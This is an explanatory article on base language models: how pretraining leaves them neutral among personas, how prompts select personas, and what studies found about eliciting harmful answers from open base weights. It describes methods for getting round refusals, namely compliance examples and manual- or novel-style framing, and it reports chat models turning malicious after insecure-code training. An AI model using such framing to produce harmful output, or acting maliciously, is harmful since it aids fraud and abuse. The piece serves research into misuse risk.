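# Base language models that do not refuse: persona neutrality and the misuse of released weights

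## What a base model is and why it favours no character

A base model is a large language model trained only to predict text. Developers of assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude first produce a base model, then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline certain requests. Some developers publish the base model as well as the finished assistant. Anyone who downloads the base model gets a network that has learned from the same text but has not had the later training, and usually does not refuse requests. This makes base models useful to researchers who study language and human behaviour, and also to people who want help with fraud or harassment.

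### Tokens, weights and two stages of training

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or emojis. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the model's basic function as predicting which tokens are most likely to come next in a given sequence, assuming the sequence comes from the same distribution as the public text of the internet. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. Repeating these steps can produce a whole essay, and because each draw is random, the same opening can lead to quite different essays.

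Pretraining is the process that makes the probabilities good. The developer gathers an enormous body of text, feeds stretches of it to a neural network, and at each position compares the network's probabilities with the token that really came next. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights (or parameters, the numbers that determine its output) so that the real token would have had a little more probability. The penalty at a single position is

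$$-\log p(x_i \mid x_1 \ldots x_{i-1}),$$

the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the real token $x_i$ after the tokens before it. A token that had probability 0.5 costs about 0.7, and one that had probability 0.01 costs about 4.6. Training lowers the average penalty over the corpus, and nothing else enters the objective.

Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic pretrained models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters for *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They used 400 billion tokens, mostly from filtered web pages and internet books, with Python code making up about a tenth. By 2023, Shanahan and colleagues described training on trillions of tokens as normal.

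In the second stage, post-training, the developer adjusts the base model's weights using dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, so that the Assistant's replies come closer to what the developer wants. Helpful and accurate replies become more likely and harmful ones less likely. For some requests, the developer wants the Assistant to refuse. Post-training produces a chat model.

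Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and let the public send messages to the chat model. Others release open weights, meaning they publish the parameters so that anyone can run and alter the model on their own hardware. They often publish both the base and post-trained versions, which allowed Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, to compare seven base models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families with their post-trained counterparts.

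### Why predicting text means modelling its authors

People wrote most of the training text for some purpose. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a network cannot predict such text well without encoding something about the person who wrote it. Suppose a sentence begins by introducing the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Almost nobody believes this, so general knowledge about rutabagas helps little in predicting the rest. A good prediction depends on what else someone with that belief would be likely to think.

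Andreas built a toy version to show the effect. He imagined an encyclopedia written by three kinds of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has one author, who writes only what they believe. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small network on them without labelling the authors.

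The network produced articles in nearly the same proportions as the committee, with 31% fitting an A-type author, 33% a B-type author, and the remaining 36% only an O-type author. A simple classifier that read the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article correctly identified which type of author had written it 98% of the time. Andreas could also steer the network by starting it from the average internal state for A-type articles, after which it produced A-type statements 89% of the time. The network as a whole therefore gave no consistent account of its toy world, but it could write as one author or another, in proportions that came from the data.

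Real text is messier, and Andreas acknowledges that real models infer their authors less cleanly than this, but he points to a case outside the toy setting. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, without their star ratings, and found a single unit that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Its value predicted whether a rating was favourable with 92% accuracy. Setting the unit to an extreme value made the network write glowing or damning reviews.

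Such a network has learned to imitate personas, the usual word for characters or authors, real or fictional, whose text it can predict. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona more tightly as the set of hidden characteristics (traits, values, style) that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends can still be one persona, because the persona and the situation together predict the behaviour. Because these characteristics persist, inferring them from earlier text makes later text easier to predict.

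### The persona selection model

In February 2026, three Anthropic researchers named this idea the persona selection model. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) claim that a language model learns during pretraining to simulate a wide range of personas, including real people, fictional characters, and real and invented AI systems. They also claim that post-training refines one of these personas, the Assistant, and that a person who talks to a chat model is mainly interacting with that character.

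On this view, each training dialogue is evidence about who the Assistant is, so training on a reply makes the Assistant more like whoever would have given it. This explains an otherwise strange result. When researchers trained chat models to write insecure code, the models also began to express a desire to harm humans. A programmer who plants vulnerabilities unasked is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training strengthened a malicious character along with the coding habit.

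Marks and colleagues credit the idea to earlier writers, including Andreas, Shanahan and colleagues, and janus, a pseudonymous author whose 2022 work supplied the terms "simulator" and "simulacra". The simulator is the base model together with the loop that samples from it, and the simulacra are the characters that appear when it runs. Shanahan and colleagues argue that a character can appear to have beliefs and goals but the simulator has none, and that there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice" of a base model. This bears directly on misuse, because users who coax a chat model into threats or abuse show that the underlying network can support unpleasant characters, not that it has a hidden self with an agenda.

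*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that simple classifiers can read emotional content from the internal states of base models as accurately as from those of their post-trained versions. This fits the claim that post-training reworks representations already built during pretraining. Marks and colleagues cite similar results for character traits, but warn that current methods may find carried-over representations more easily than new ones, which would make the evidence for this claim look stronger than it is.

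It is unclear how much of a chat model's behaviour the Assistant explains. Marks and colleagues describe two opposite views. In one, the language model has aims of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. In the other, it is more like an operating system, which runs the character without having any aims. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a plain-language summary of the work, adds that longer and heavier post-training might make future systems less persona-like. Both doubts are mostly about what post-training adds, so they do little to weaken the first claim, which is the one that matters for base models.

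### What neutrality among personas means

Persona neutrality means that a base model favours no persona beyond what its training text and the prompt make likely. Some personas are still more likely than others, because some kinds of writer are much more common on the web. Kang and colleagues note that pretrained models reflect the demographics and discourse habits of web-scale data, but leave open which groups are over- or under-represented. If nine tenths of Andreas's committee had been A-type authors, his network would presumably have written about nine tenths of its articles in their manner.

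The neutrality lies in the objective. The penalty in pretraining depends only on the probability of the token that came next. It has no term for whether the author was honest or kind, or was breaking the law. If a corpus contains a doctor's advice and a fraudster's letter, the network pays for a bad prediction of the letter on the same scale as for a bad prediction of the advice, and training improves both. A decent persona gets no credit for being decent. It can gain an advantage only by being common in the corpus, or by fitting the text that comes before. (A developer can change what is common by choosing the corpus, which is the idea behind the pretraining safeguards that come later.)

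Kang and colleagues measured how closely base models match the spread of human authors. They gave each model the beginning of a real conversation, had it write the human's next turn eight times, and compared the results with what people had written. Their main score, MAUVE, runs from 0 to 1 and approaches 1 when two collections contain the same kinds of text in the same proportions. On Reddit threads and two large collections of chats between people and AI systems, base models scored 0.95 to 0.97. The post-trained versions scored substantially lower, by varying amounts.

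A travel-planning exercise shows the difference. Whoever played the customer had a private list of wishes, including outdoor seating, and the other party opened by asking how the customer was doing. The human and the base model both said they were fine. The post-trained model said it was fine and immediately asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Its only manner was that of something given a task, and it kept that manner while playing a customer.

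These were ordinary conversations in English, so the scores provide little direct evidence about fraudsters. They do support the general view that a base model can write as many different authors, while a chat model has one dominant voice. Kang and colleagues also acknowledge that their base models can produce harmful output, which they want for some purposes. For example, a simulated online community needs abusive members to be a good test of moderation.

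Marks and colleagues tested preference more directly in a small experiment. They wrote a message in which a human says that a coin toss will decide which of two tasks the model must do, and stopped the text just before the result. The chat model Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to choose one kind of task and avoid the other, which in their example was a request for help in poisoning a city. The chat model continued with the result that led to the task it favours 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. This tilt persisted across fifty variants. The base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically put the chances at about even.

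This result comes from one developer's model in an artificial setting. Still, the variants swapped which task went with heads, so a habit of writing "heads" could not have produced the preference. The result also fits slightly poorly with the operating-system picture of chat models, since the preference appeared in the human's part of the text, where the Assistant was not speaking.

In a text, a refusal is a particular speaker declining a particular request. Many people in the training corpus refuse requests, such as a pharmacist who will not discuss a dose with a stranger, but many others answer without hesitation. A pure predictor favours no character, so it gives a refusal high probability only where the likely author of the next line would refuse, and the preceding text largely determines who that author is. Some base models do refuse fairly often, for reasons that fit this account and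 are discussed later. An unhelpful answer is not always a refusal, since a base model may wander off the subject or not know the answer.

### Fourteen conversations

Before post-training became routine, developers could get a base model to act as an assistant by writing one into the prompt. Askell and colleagues used fourteen fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in total, between a human and an AI that was always polite, helpful and accurate. They placed these before the user's real message and let the base model continue the text. This technique, called few-shot prompting, gives the model a few examples of a pattern to follow and does not change its weights. Two of the researchers wrote the conversations ad hoc, before any of the tests existed.

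None of the fourteen examples showed the AI refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation. Yet the researchers saw that the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour, and the prompt improved scores on about fifty comparisons they had written to test harmlessness. The natural explanation is that the examples selected a persona with traits that they did not demonstrate. In human writing, someone who is always courteous and careful is also likely to balk at helping with a crime.

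A second test gave the models 1,000 text openings, half of them labelled toxic, and used an automatic detector to score the toxicity of what they wrote next. Without the prompt, toxicity rose steadily with model size, after both toxic and harmless openings. With the prompt, toxicity fell, and after toxic openings the reduction grew with model size, most visibly from about 12 billion parameters upward. Automatic detectors are crude, and Askell and colleagues mention that they have known biases in labelling text about certain minorities, but these flaws alone are unlikely to explain why the two trends moved in opposite directions.

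They also found that they could train the prompt's effect into the weights, so that a persona that had needed a prompt of a few thousand words became the model's default. They trained a model to make the same predictions without the prompt that the original model made with it, a method they call context distillation. The training minimised the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. On many of their tests the distilled model did about as well as the prompted one, though human raters slightly preferred the prompted model, choosing it in about 53% of comparisons.

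Others repeated the exercise with newer open weights. *In-Context Alignment* (2023) describes how the base version of Llama 2, without fine-tuning, answers as an assistant after seeing example answers. A search tool chooses the most relevant examples from a set of 9,716.

Askell and colleagues expected prompting to have significant limits as a way of making models safe. A prompted model may only imitate honesty, for instance by implying that it can book a flight when it cannot. Safety also depends on who writes the prompt. A company that runs a base model on its own servers can put the fourteen conversations before every message, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave them out or write fourteen others about a different character.

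## How the preceding text decides whether harmful text follows

A base model's only clues about who is speaking are in the preceding text, so someone who writes fourteen conversations about a different character will get that character. Researchers use the term "conditioning" for changing what a model is likely to write next by changing the text before it. The same short formula describes conditioning whether the character is a helpful assistant, a swindler or somebody who declines to answer.

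### A weighted average over authors

Suppose that any of several personas might be the author of a text. The probability that a base model continues the text in a particular way is then roughly

$$p(\text{text} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{persona}} p(\text{text} \mid \text{persona}, \text{prompt}) \; p(\text{persona} \mid \text{prompt}).$$

Here "prompt" means everything on the page so far, and "text" means one possible continuation. The term $p(\text{text} \mid \text{persona}, \text{prompt})$ is the probability that a given persona would continue the prompt with that text. The term $p(\text{persona} \mid \text{prompt})$ is the probability, given the prompt, that this persona is the one writing. These second probabilities add up to 1 across all personas, so the sum is a weighted average of how likely each persona is to write the text. *PICLe* (Choi and Li, 2024) treats a language model's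 output this way, as a mixture of persona distributions.

Conjuring gives a harmless example. Someone asks how a magician makes a coin vanish, and only two kinds of author could be writing the reply. A professional magician guards the secret and explains it 2% of the time. A writer of beginners' manuals explains it 95% of the time. If the question alone gives the professional a weight of 0.9 and the manual writer a weight of 0.1, the probability of an explanation is

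$$0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.95 = 0.113,$$

or about 11%. The network's information about the trick is the same whichever author is speaking. Anything in the prompt that moves weight from the professional to the manual writer makes an explanation more likely, and no parameter of the model has to change.

The formula describes the model's output, not a procedure inside it. A base model has no list of authors and no separate step in which it picks one. Andreas's small network, for instance, learned to distinguish its author types without labels.

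### Examples as evidence

The weights follow from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

$$p(\text{persona} \mid \text{prompt}) = \frac{p(\text{prompt} \mid \text{persona}) \; p(\text{persona})}{p(\text{prompt})}.$$

The starting probability $p(\text{persona})$, which pretraining safeguards are meant to change, reflects how common that kind of writer is in the training text. The likelihood $p(\text{prompt} \mid \text{persona})$ is the probability that this persona would write the prompt. Comparing two personas is easiest in odds, because the denominator is the same for every persona and cancels.

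Suppose the prompt now opens with worked examples, each a question about a trick followed by a full explanation. The manual writer, whom we can call the willing author, starts with a probability of 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9. If each example is ten times more likely to come from the willing author than from the guarded one, each example multiplies those odds by ten.

| Examples in the prompt | Odds of the willing author | Probability of the willing author | Probability of an explanation |
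|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:9 | 10% | 11% |
| 1 | 10:9 | 53% | 51% |
| 2 | 100:9 | 92% | 87% |
| 3 | 1000:9 | 99% | 94% |

After three examples, a willing author goes from unlikely to nearly certain. This matters for misuse because the same arithmetic applies to any subject that some authors discuss and others refuse to discuss. A few lines of text can remove most of the weight on personas who would refuse.

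Few-shot prompting of this kind relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed that the model is in effect inferring what kind of document it is in. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits them with being the first to propose this interpretation. Their example is a prompt that gives Albert Einstein's nationality as German and Mahatma Gandhi's as Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI announced in 2020, gave the highest probability to "Polish", although nobody had trained it to match names with nationalities. Its training text contained many short biographies, in which a nationality usually follows a name, and the two examples are strong evidence that this is the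 pattern to continue.

In the mathematical version, each training document has a hidden "concept" that governs which tokens tend to follow which. To predict such documents well, a model must infer the concept from the text so far. Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, this inference also makes a model learn from examples in its prompt. The odds calculation is the same as before, with many concepts instead of two authors. With $n$ examples in the prompt, the likelihood of a wrong concept relative to the right one is $\exp(n \cdot r)$, where $r$ is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If $r$ settles at a negative value, this ratio shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, and nearly all the probability goes to the right concept.

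One assumption of the proof is that the information within each example outweighs the confusion at the joins between examples. A real biography would not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so a list of examples is an unlikely document, which makes the inference harder. Longer examples help because a larger share of the prompt then looks like ordinary text.

Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on a thousand artificial documents, about 10 million tokens in total, generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. When the training documents all came from a single concept, extra examples did not help, which supports the idea that in-context learning means choosing among alternatives learned beforehand. The networks also failed on prompts drawn from concepts missing from their training data. If personas work the same way, examples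 can make a model write like a kind of author it has learned, but are much less effective when it has not learned that kind of writing.

Choi and Li applied the idea to personas. They used 99 personas, each with 500 statements that such a person would agree with and 500 that they would not. For example, an agreeable person would agree that it is important to treat others with kindness and respect. Without any examples, Llama-2-chat, a chat model from Meta, gave the answer that fitted the persona 65.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Three randomly chosen examples raised this to 79.7%. Three examples that were far more probable from the persona than from the unprompted model raised it to 88.1%, as one would expect if the ratio of likelihoods moves the weights. Simply telling the model which persona to adopt lowered the score to 53.9%.

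GPT-J, an older and weaker base model, reached only 67.0% with its best three examples. This suggests that the jump to 99% in the table is optimistic. The gap does not show that base models respond less to evidence about a persona, because the two models differ in age, size and training.

### Why the arithmetic overstates

The calculation treats each example as independent evidence, which real examples seldom are. Three explanations of conjuring tricks in the same format and tone probably have the same writer, so the second adds less evidence than the first. Multiplying by ten each time therefore counts some of the evidence more than once.

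Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured how quickly the returns diminish. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, up to 128 example answers from a persona, such as someone who believes that life has no meaning, and recorded the probability that its next answer would fit. Leaving out a second intervention that acted directly on the model's internal state, their formula for the log of the odds after $N$ examples is

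$$b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $b$ is the log of the starting odds, $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$ measures how fast further examples lose value. The conjuring table corresponds to $\alpha = 0$. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, a figure chosen here only for illustration, three examples would count as about 1.7. The willing author would then reach 86% instead of 99%, and it would take nine examples to reach 99%.

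The resulting curve is S-shaped. When a persona starts out very unlikely, the first examples change its probability little, a few more raise it sharply, and then it levels off. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the constants to part of their data and predicted the rest, and their predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measurements. The fit is impressive, but the full formula has four adjustable constants and describes averages over many prompts better than individual prompts. The experiments also used chat models answering yes-or-no questions, which is very different from a base model writing an essay.

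The order of the examples also affects accuracy. Under the simple calculation it should not, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. Xie and colleagues tried all 24 orders of sets of four examples, and accuracy differed by 10 to 40% between orders of the same set. They also found settings in which a network did better with no examples than with one or a few, apparently because the unfamiliar layout of the prompt initially reduced its accuracy.

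A more basic objection is that the models may not be doing Bayesian inference at all. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, using a drug trial to explain the idea. Suppose a forecaster has seen the results of the first fifty patients and makes up the next fifty from its own predictions. The invented results add no information, so on average they should not change the forecast. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed versions of this test in some settings with simple artificial data. Their predictions were stable over short runs of self-generated data but drifted over longer ones. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

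More recent models also do badly when they have to state probabilities. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) had models play twenty questions and classify imaginary proteins, reporting probabilities after each new piece of evidence. When the models didn't write out their reasoning before answering, they all ended with at least 30 percentage points less probability on the right answer than an agent following Bayes' rule. Reasoning closed most of the gap. But a stated probability is different from the weight that a persona carries in a model's predictions, just as a reader may recognise an author's style within a paragraph and still be unable to give a sensible probability that the author wrote it. These failures are therefore only weak evidence against the mixture account.

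The mathematical support is also limited. Xie and colleagues assumed that the model fits its training distribution exactly, and they worked with text much simpler than English. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that their result does not prove that models perform Bayesian inference on arbitrary natural-language prompts.

However, the argument about misuse requires only that text typical of a willing author make willing continuations more probable, not that the model perform exact inference. The persona experiments suggest that such text has this effect, as does the success of Askell and colleagues' fourteen conversations, which used the same mechanism to produce a better-behaved character. The objections instead undermine any confident prediction of how many examples a particular request would need.

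### Reports, threads and novels

A prompt without examples can still contain a lot of evidence about its author. Its heading, vocabulary and assumed reader make some authors more probable than others, long before the text reaches the point where an author might refuse.

In the vanishing coin example, a direct question leaves the reply open, and a guarded professional might well answer it. If the page instead begins with the title of a beginners' manual, a table of contents and the opening of a chapter on the coin trick, the author is very unlikely to be a guarded professional, since such people rarely write manuals. The change also affects the other term in the formula, because even a secretive author who had reached that chapter would be unlikely to refuse to continue. A refusal has no natural place in a manual, where nobody has asked for anything.

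Other kinds of document also affect how likely harmful text is to follow. A report implies an author who has finished the investigation and intends to present the results. A forum thread has many authors, so if one objects to giving away a secret, the next can still explain it. In a novel, the narrator keeps describing the scene even if a character refuses to talk. The training text contains many complete documents of each type and few that break off with an apology to the reader.

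These formats do not reliably produce what a user wants. A novelist can cut to the next morning just as a magician begins a trick, and readers do not expect the trick to work if they try it at home. A thread can fill up with jokes or complaints. The persona that the document makes likely comes with all its habits, including a novelist's indifference to technical accuracy, so a user who chooses a document type for its lack of refusals also gets its standards of precision.

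### Deception without a deceiver

A base model can write a deceptive letter without meaning to deceive its reader. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story completed by the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he has been pursuing the same one, and David writes a lukewarm reference that leaves her with little chance. To write the story, the model has to represent what David wants and what Linda does not know, but the wish to mislead her belongs to David. A human novelist could write the same scene without wishing anyone ill.

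The same holds when someone uses the text to deceive. Suppose a pupil has a base model continue a note from a parent to a teacher, which falsely says that a flooded kitchen ruined the homework. The model assigns high probability to details that a parent would include in such a note, perhaps when the pipe burst or an apology for the trouble. It cannot check whether the kitchen flooded, and its training objective does not distinguish a true note from a false one that reads equally well. The intention to deceive is the pupil's, because the pupil knows there was no flood and hands in the note anyway.

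A base model can therefore write deceptive text without extra work, whether or not it has hidden aims. A fraudster needs only fluent text in the voice of someone trustworthy, so evidence that the model has no such aims would not make its letters less persuasive.

### How the output goes wrong

Base models are also frustrating to use, for reasons that mostly come from the same formula. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning* that a base model given a direct request may repeat the question, add further questions, or supply background instead of an answer. When it does answer, the answer may be simplistic or just "I don't know".

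These unanswered questions, ignored instructions and thin answers are not refusals. A question about the capital of France could be the first line of a quiz, in which case the most likely next line is a question about the capital of Spain. An instruction to summarise a chapter under three headings reads like part of a school assignment, so the model may add a deadline and a marking scheme instead of writing the summary. In both cases the model accurately predicts a document the user did not want. Thin answers have a similar source, since many people who reply to questions online know little and write one line.

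Longer outputs are also harder to keep on subject, because each sampled token joins the prompt and an odd choice early on counts as evidence about the author from then on. If a manual strays into an anecdote, the model gives slightly more probability to text that belongs in a memoir. If each sentence had a 2% chance of leaving the subject for good, a thirty-sentence passage would stay on it only about 55% of the time. Falck and colleagues also found that models' predictions shifted on average over long runs of self-generated data, even though no new information had arrived. This suggests a further problem, but their data were much simpler than prose, so how far it explains wandering essays is uncertain.

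Marks and colleagues discuss a character in a story who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have known better and wanted the character to be wrong, or may have believed it too. Similarly, a base model can invent a fact either because the persona it is continuing would get the matter wrong, or because the network has not learned the fact and produces something plausible instead. The reader sees the same confident sentence in either case. Asking for an expert's document helps with the first problem, since it makes an informed author more likely, but not with the second, because an expert persona cannot draw on information that the network lacks.

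Wang and colleagues describe a prevalent assumption that poor instruction-following protects base models from misuse. They reject this assumption based on the tests described next. There is reason to doubt it even without those tests, because sampling is random and a person running the model on their own hardware can generate many continuations and discard the bad ones. This works only if they can tell which ones are bad. Almost anyone can judge whether a begging letter sounds sincere, and a false detail in it doesn't harm the sender. But one invented step can ruin a technical procedure, and a reader who needs the instructions would struggle to notice it. Base models' unreliability is therefore a bigger obstacle for someone seeking expertise than for someone who wants persuasive or abusive prose.

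## What tests of base models on harmful requests found

Researchers can test whether clumsiness makes base models safe by giving them harmful requests and grading the answers. Wang and colleagues appear to have been the first to do this systematically, in April 2024. Earlier security research had focused on chat models and usually recorded only whether a model refused, or whether its answer contained anything harmful. Those measures work for chat models, which tend either to refuse or to help competently. Base models often do neither, so Wang and colleagues also graded how useful each answer would be to the person asking.

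### Five base models and 240 questions

The tests used five base models from 2023: Meta's Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 70B), and two Chinese models, Baichuan2 and InternLM, with 7 billion each. The 240 questions were split evenly among eight kinds of use that OpenAI prohibits: illegal activity, hate speech, malware, fraud, physical harm, pornography, invasion of privacy and economic harm.

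GPT-4, a chat model from OpenAI, scored every answer from 1 to 5 on five aspects. The first, which the paper calls relevance, actually measures how far the answer complies with the harmful request. The others are clarity, factual accuracy, depth (how well the answer supports what it proposes) and detail (whether it includes enough technical information to act on). The overall risk score is the average of the five.

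Each base model answered the questions under several conditions, including one where it received only the question and one where it first received examples the researchers had written. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the chat versions of the same models on a small amount of harmful data, a technique called Shadow Alignment.

The 7B Llama 2 averaged 3.05 when given only the question. Its obedience score was fairly high at 3.93, but it scored only about 2 for depth and for detail, which fits the thin answers that base models tend to give. Adding the researchers' examples raised the average to 4.30, above the 3.93 of the fine-tuned chat version. The examples also produced higher scores than fine-tuning on the other four models. Model size made little difference, since the three sizes of Llama 2 all scored between 4.15 and 4.30. Wang and colleagues concluded that base models can produce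 answers as risky as those of models fine-tuned for malicious purposes, and that almost anyone could get them to do so.

### The same weights after different prompts

The most telling result for persona neutrality is one that the paper hardly discusses. Wang and colleagues also tried URIAL, a fixed prompt that Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues published in 2023 to make base models behave like well-mannered assistants without any training. In a further condition, they used a few ordinary examples in which an older OpenAI model had answered the questions put to it. These are the scores for the 70B Llama 2:

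| What the model received | Obedience | Clarity | Factuality | Depth | Detail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 3.55 | 4.01 | 3.86 | 2.21 | 2.02 | 3.13 |
| Well-behaved examples (URIAL) | 1.22 | 4.99 | 4.99 | 3.77 | 1.49 | 3.29 |
| Ordinary examples of compliance | 4.72 | 4.30 | 4.47 | 2.50 | 2.55 | 3.71 |
| The researchers' own examples | 4.22 | 4.97 | 4.85 | 3.65 | 3.30 | 4.20 |
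| Bare question, to a chat version fine-tuned for harm | 3.14 | 4.86 | 4.79 | 3.44 | 2.28 | 3.70 |

The first four rows come from one set of weights. On a scale of 1 to 5, obedience to harmful requests averaged 1.22 after the well-behaved examples in the URIAL prompt and 4.72 after the examples of compliance. If every answer had scored either 1 or 5, the model would have obeyed about 6% of requests after the first prompt and about 93% after the second. GPT-4 also gave a 1 to answers that were off the subject, but near-perfect marks for clarity and accuracy suggest that the answers after the URIAL prompt were mostly coherent refusals or warnings.

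The two prompts' obedience scores differed more in larger models. In the 7B Llama 2, the scores were 2.52 and 4.57, about two points apart. In the 13B and 70B versions the gap was about three and a half points, almost entirely because scores under the well-behaved prompt were lower. Similarly, Askell and colleagues found in 2021 that their prompt reduced toxicity more in larger models. This suggests that a more capable base model stays closer to the character in its prompt, which helps both careful companies and fraudsters. The evidence is thin, though, since it comes from three sizes of one model.

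The two prompts differed in style as well as in how the assistant behaved, so the change in obedience may have more than one cause. Work on chat models points to the assistant's behaviour as a cause. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) reports that safety-trained models are influenced by whether the assistant in an example complies with a genuinely harmful request, and that the topic of the harmless examples does not explain the effect.

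### What a refusal scores

The table also shows a problem with the risk score. The URIAL prompt made the 70B model refuse or evade almost everything, yet the model's average score rose from 3.13 with the bare question to 3.29 with URIAL. The average rose for all five base models, which, taken at face value, would mean that a prompt designed to make base models behave well made every one of them more dangerous.

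A refusal can score well on three of the five aspects. In an example published by Wang and colleagues, the 7B model answered a question about manipulating search rankings by explaining the practice, calling it a serious problem and suggesting how to report it. GPT-4 gave this answer 1 for obedience and 1 for detail, but 5 for clarity, accuracy and depth. The answer's average was 3.4, higher than the 7B model's average of 3.05 on bare questions.

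Any average below about 3.4 is therefore hard to interpret. For instance, Wang and colleagues cite averages above 3 in English, Chinese, German and French as evidence that their method works across languages, but a model that politely declined in all four languages could also have averaged above 3.

Obedience and detail are the two aspects on which a refusal should get the lowest mark. Averaging only those two, using the published scores, gives a fairer comparison:

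| Base model | Bare question | Well-behaved examples (URIAL) | Ordinary examples of compliance | The researchers' own examples | Chat version fine-tuned for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.1 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2.9 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.8 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 2.3 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| InternLM 7B | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 2.8 |

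The claim of parity with malicious fine-tuning still holds, and the researchers' examples widen their lead over fine-tuning on four of the five models. Even the ordinary examples do about as well as fine-tuning or better.

However, the fine-tuned chat models were a weak comparison. On the bare question, the fine-tuned 70B chat model scored 3.14 for obedience, while the base model, which had no harmful training, scored 3.55. The 13B models show the same pattern, and the 7B Llama models were level. The fine-tuned models combined high clarity with middling obedience, as the 7B Llama model did with the URIAL prompt, so they were probably still refusing many requests. Wang and colleagues showed parity with one fine-tuning method as they ran it, and more thorough fine-tuning might have produced higher scores. This matters less for the question of misuse, because the base models' own scores were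 high.

The practical meaning of a high score is less clear. Wang and colleagues refined their marking instructions until people approved of 87.5% of GPT-4's explanations for its scores, but those people were checking GPT-4's reasoning, not whether the answers would work. One published answer scored 5, the full mark, on all five aspects, including technical detail, for a list of familiar ways to game a search engine, such as making sure the website loads quickly. If an answer like that can earn a 5, the scores are good evidence that base models will go along with harmful requests but weak evidence that they give expert help.

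### Newer tests and their conflicting rates

Since then, researchers have mostly reported rates, such as the share of harmful requests that a model answers with harmful content. In experiments described later, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found harmfulness rates of 68.6% and 85.4% in two base models. Other results are much lower.

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) introduced a test for base models that measures how readily they complete unsafe text. An ordinary base model trained for comparison produced harmful completions 44% of the time. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) used the same set of prompts on another ordinary base model, also trained for the study, and the rate was 9.89%, less than a quarter of the earlier figure. Both studies were mainly about making base models safer during pretraining, and their methods reduced these rates considerably.

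*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) gave 20 harmful prompts to each of 14 models, including base models, chat models and "uncensored" models modified to remove refusals. Compliance rates ranged from 5% to 100%. Chat models were mostly at the low end, while base and uncensored models were at the high end. With only 20 prompts, one answer changes a model's rate by five percentage points, so the grouping is more informative than any individual rate. By contrast, the three recent base models tested in *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) refused between 29.5% and 97.5% of direct harmful requests, which the next section discusses.

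These rates do not all measure the same thing, so a single rate can be correct and still give a misleading picture of the model. If a base model receives 100 harmful requests, refuses 30, wanders off the subject in 60 and writes something harmful in 10, its refusal rate is 30% and its harmfulness rate is 10%. A researcher who counted every answer without a refusal as compliance would report a compliance rate of 70%.

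The rates also depend on the prompt, and most of these tests use only one. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, adding a few ordinary examples to the prompt raised the 70B model's obedience score from 3.55 to 4.72. Someone who has downloaded the weights can add such examples, or try again after a bad answer. A low rate on bare requests therefore indicates how a base model behaves by default, but is much weaker evidence about what a determined user could get from it.

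### GPT-3 and extremist text

Most of the evidence on deceptive and extremist writing comes from studies of GPT-3. These studies are relevant because the original GPT-3 was a base model, but OpenAI never released its weights. Researchers used it through OpenAI's own service, where the company could filter its output and withdraw access. GPT-3 is also several generations out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

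McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, examined what GPT-3 could offer violent extremists. Their terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had studied the earlier model GPT-2 the year before. To get extremist manifestos from GPT-2, the centre had to train it on a large collection of them for 10 to 12 hours. The resulting model wrote everything like a manifesto and could not easily switch to another ideology.

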